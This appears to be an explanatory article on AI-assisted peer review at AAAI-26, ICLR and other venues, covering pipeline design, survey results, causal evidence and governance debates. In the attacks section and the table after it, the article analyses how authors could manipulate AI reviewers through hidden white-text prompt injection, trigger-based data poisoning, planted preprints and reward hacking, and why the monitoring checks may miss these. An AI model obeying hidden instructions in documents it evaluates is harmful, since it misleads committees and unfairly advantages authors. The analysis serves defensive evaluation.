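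2. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the paper in five stages: its story (the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports it), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related work.
3. It combined its findings into a draft with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
4. In a self-critique, it compared the draft with the paper and looked for unsupported claims, factual errors and incomplete citations.
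5. It revised the draft into the final review.

The system saved logs and intermediate results for auditing. The organisers inspected the output for a first batch of 30 percent of the papers before letting the system finish the rest. A second model, o4-mini, then checked the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, bias and missing sections, and people read the reviews it flagged. Before the pilot, AAAI (2025) had promised that human experts would review all AI-generated content. The organisers' final check covered only flagged reviews, so whether the promise was kept for most papers depended on the committee members in charge of them.

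The organisers checked 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews and found no invented works and only one error, a wrong venue. They also planted 783 flaws in published papers. The system identified 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for GPT-5 with a single prompt. However, two people checked 35 of these flaws and agreed that only 22 were worth raising in a review.

### What authors and reviewers thought of it

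The organisers surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated the AI reviews better on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from -2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

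| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviews were useful at AAAI-26 | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| They would be useful in future peer review | Everyone | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| It found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
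| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Participation was voluntary, and the responses cover at most 9 percent of the AI reviews. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer, and everyone knew which review came from the AI. Authors might also resent human reviewers for low scores, whereas the AI gave no scores.

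The overall comparison also mixes different proportions of respondents, since authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, this difference makes the human reviews look worse. Biswas and colleagues also analysed authors and committee members separately and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly.

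In 320 written comments, respondents praised the AI reviews for being thorough, making practical suggestions and catching technical errors that humans had missed. The most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and a shallow understanding of its field. Some feared that authors would start writing to suit the AI's preferences, or that its reviews would mislead the people making decisions.

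These answers show that many participants found the reviews helpful, but nobody checked whether the criticisms they liked were correct. Wang, Li and colleagues likewise write in their survey of the field that helpful reviews do not establish that an evaluation is reliable or accountable.

### Which attacks the organisers prepared for

Biswas and colleagues withhold the exact prompts to make prompt injection harder and to stop authors from tailoring papers to those prompts. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that the system had AI-based and conventional safeguards to detect attacks, and that the organisers had tested it against known attacks. Neither document explains these safeguards, gives the test results or states how many papers contained hidden instructions. The organisers instead reported several papers that revealed their authors' identities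 and a few with possible ethical problems, such as software licence violations.

The check by o4-mini was unlikely to catch a successful attack because the model was not given the papers. A well-written review that left out a serious flaw would have looked fine. In the self-critique, GPT-5 compared the review with the paper, but it would have read any hidden instruction again.

OCR can protect a model from hidden text if the model receives only the OCR output. AAAI also supplied the PDF, and OpenAI's software passes on both the text extracted from a PDF and images of its pages. White text on a white page could therefore still reach GPT-5 unless another safeguard removed it. The organisers could have found such text by comparing the OCR output with the text extracted from the PDF, but they do not report doing so.

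For the literature search, the prompt instructed GPT-5 to rely on work published at leading venues and disregard preprints. If GPT-5 follows this instruction, a planted preprint is less useful to an attacker, but the model may also describe an idea as new when a recent preprint already contains it.

### What an attacker loses without a score

Without a score or recommendation, an attacker has no number to raise, but the written review can still favour a paper.

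| Attack | What no longer works | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Asking for a top score or a recommendation to accept | Asking for praise, or only for criticisms that are easy to answer |
| Data poisoning | Teaching the model to answer a trigger with "strong accept" | Teaching it to praise papers that contain the trigger |
| Retrieval poisoning | Changing a novelty score | Making the review call an old idea new, or credit a new one to a planted paper |
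| Reward hacking | Keeping the version with the highest official score | Practising on a public model and comparing its written reviews |

AAAI's setup weakens reward hacking more than the other attacks. AAAI also did not let authors try the system before submitting, so they never saw its review of an earlier draft. The AI review did not change after authors replied, so they could not influence it with the kind of confident reply that raised AI scores in the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues.

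Withholding AI scores from a committee removes only part of the harm from prompt injection. In the urology experiment by Choi and colleagues, hidden text also made AI reviewers miss more of the planted flaws, which would hurt a committee that relies on AI reviews to find such flaws.

The effect of a flattering AI review depends on how much the committee relies on it. Only 13.8 percent of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but people do not always notice what influences them. The risk is probably greatest in the first phase, when a paper may have only two human reviews. A hostile review, such as one distorted by a planted paper, could also do the most harm in that phase, because authors cannot reply if AAAI rejects their paper then.

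The pilot cannot show whether AI reviews changed acceptance decisions, because every paper received one. If AAAI had withheld the AI review from a random tenth of the papers, it could have compared their acceptance rates and the quality of the committee's discussions with those of the other papers.

### Evidence from ICLR

ICLR 2025 gave AI a smaller role and did run a randomised trial. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an AI agent that gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review selected for feedback, the agent posted advice on any comments it flagged as problematic. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the advice, and the agent did not edit the review itself.

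Baumann and colleagues note that 27 percent of the reviewers who received this feedback updated their reviews. Some would presumably have done so anyway, so measuring the effect of the feedback requires a comparison with reviewers who received none. An author has less to gain from manipulating this kind of feedback agent than from manipulating an AI reviewer, because the agent advises reviewers on their reports and does not write an assessment of the paper.

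Private use of AI may have had more influence on decisions at ICLR a year earlier. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) analysed 28,028 reviews of 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The researchers paired papers that had similar topics, reviews and scores, but only one in each pair had received an AI-assisted review. The paper with the AI-assisted review was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted on average, and 4.9 points more likely if it was borderline.

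The researchers call this a causal effect, but the study is observational because nobody assigned AI-assisted reviews at random. Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't. As an invented example, suppose AI has no effect, and papers have a 34 percent chance of acceptance with a lenient reviewer and 28 percent with a strict one. If 75 percent of the reviewers who use AI were lenient, but only 25 percent of the others were, the acceptance rates would be 32.5 percent with AI-assisted reviews and 29.5 percent without. That 3-point gap would come entirely from the difference in leniency between the two groups of reviewers.

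Matching similar papers removes only the differences that researchers can measure. The study also compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, which rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. In the randomised ICML 2026 experiment, banning AI made almost no difference to acceptance, but many reviewers ignored the ban and models had changed since 2024. The 3.1-point figure is a reason to test for an effect, but it is too uncertain to use as an estimate of the effect's size.

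### How much should AI decide?

AAAI's organisers want AI to add information while people make every decision. In the 2025 announcement, AAAI's president, Stephen Smith, said language models would complement human expertise, not replace it. Biswas and colleagues conclude that current systems can already help with peer review, but they want more research on how to combine them with human reviewers.

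The pilot is strong evidence that a conference can produce AI reviews at this scale, and the survey is reasonable evidence that many people like them. Neither shows that the committee made better decisions. A randomised comparison could test the organisers' view, especially if some of the papers contained attacks.

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. They say AI reviewing must, at minimum, preserve the variety of reviewers' opinions and be hard for authors to manipulate. Before deployment, they want tests against attacks, an acceptable rate of false alarms, and publication of the prompts, model versions and other details. They accept AI for tasks whose results a person can check quickly, such as finding formatting errors or invented references.

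Baumann and colleagues cite as evidence that AI reviews resemble one another and that papers received higher scores after an automated rewrite. This evidence applies only partly to AAAI-26, which published no AI scores and added a single AI review to the human ones. But AAAI used the same system for every paper, so any blind spot or successful attack could affect the whole conference. Baumann and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that humans are biased too. They argue that different people's errors partly cancel out, while a shared system can repeat the same error across papers.

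Baumann and colleagues disagree with AAAI most directly about secrecy. They want conferences to publish their prompts so that outsiders can test them, while AAAI withholds its prompts to stop attackers from doing the same. Both have a point, since tests that reveal a weakness also show an author how to exploit it. An independent team with confidential access could test the system without publishing the prompts, but submitting authors would have to trust that team.

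Baumann and colleagues also cite a survey in which 56 percent of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. This is compatible with AAAI's more favourable results, because people can find a review useful and still not want it to be official, and because the AAAI respondents were judging reviews they had received.

Better models could satisfy the two conditions, but Baumann and colleagues would still want researchers to decide who is accountable for mistakes and how much oversight is needed. They cite a NeurIPS 2026 experiment as an example of proper evaluation. The experiment randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with free use of a language model, or with structured assistance. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

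**Limits on every reviewer's authority.** In their proposal for reforming peer review, Wang, Spinde and colleagues focus on what a review can do to a decision, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They want four changes:

- The person or system that criticises a paper should not alone turn that criticism into a recommendation to accept or reject.
- Someone else should check whether important judgments are clear and supported by evidence.
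- Authors should be able to challenge a judgment, and the venue should be able to reverse it.
- Reviews that influenced a decision but later proved poorly supported should stay on record.

AAAI-26 met the first of these for its AI reviewer, which gave criticism without a recommendation. It did not meet the third in the first phase, when authors whose papers were rejected had no chance to reply.

The proposal relies on the argument that nobody can reliably judge novelty and significance at the time of the decision, so better or more reviewers cannot remove the uncertainty. If researchers found a reliable way to measure these qualities in advance, the argument would be much weaker. The proposal also requires more checking from a community that already lacks reviewers. The second checker cannot verify novelty either, but could still catch a criticism that misquotes the paper or lacks evidence.

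Some venues do not want reviewers to use AI at all, or at least not to write their reports. NeurIPS prohibits AI-written reports in its 2026 track for position papers because the submissions are confidential. Better privacy guarantees might resolve that concern, but a more accurate model would not. OpenAI agreed not to keep or log AAAI-26's papers, but a reviewer with an ordinary chatbot account may not have that protection.

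*Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article about AI in journal peer review, argues that journals should run their own governed AI systems as an alternative to reviewers secretly using chatbots. Reviewers who rely on similar chatbots can make the same errors, and the journal doesn't know what prompts they used or what happens to the data. Bans are hard to enforce, though ICML caught 506 reviewers who broke one.

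Privacy guarantees would not satisfy people who object to AI reviewing on principle. Many respondents in the AAAI survey said AI reviewing undermines the trust and human effort that peer review depends on. Accuracy tests cannot settle this objection because it is about what peer review should be.

### Rules for upcoming conferences

AAAI is continuing the pilot at AAAI-27, again without AI ratings or recommendations. According to the call for papers, reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own, so it cannot shape their first impression. The AI will also summarise the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members. These summaries can also influence decisions, for example by leaving out a reviewer's objection.

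Authors who try to manipulate the system with prompt injection risk penalties ranging from rejection of the paper to a multi-year ban from AAAI conferences. The call gives few details about how AAAI will detect such attempts.

AAAI promises that humans will make the decisions, but the AI review's official status is less clear. According to the call, the AI review has no formal role but complements the two human reviews in the first phase, when a committee member decides which papers continue. On another page, AAAI (2026) promises three reviewers per paper in that phase, which matches the call only if the AI counts as one of them.

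QIP, a quantum information conference, lets each reviewer decide whether to use AI. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* requires reviewers to read and judge the paper themselves, verify any AI analysis they rely on, and disclose how they used AI.

AI can also influence decisions outside the review itself. Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review, and that conferences rarely disclose this kind of automation. A model that screens papers can have more authority than AAAI's reviewer if nobody checks the papers it removes. Baumann and colleagues also report that some venues are experimenting with fully automated reviewers, and cite Agents4Science, the conference for AI-written research, as an example.
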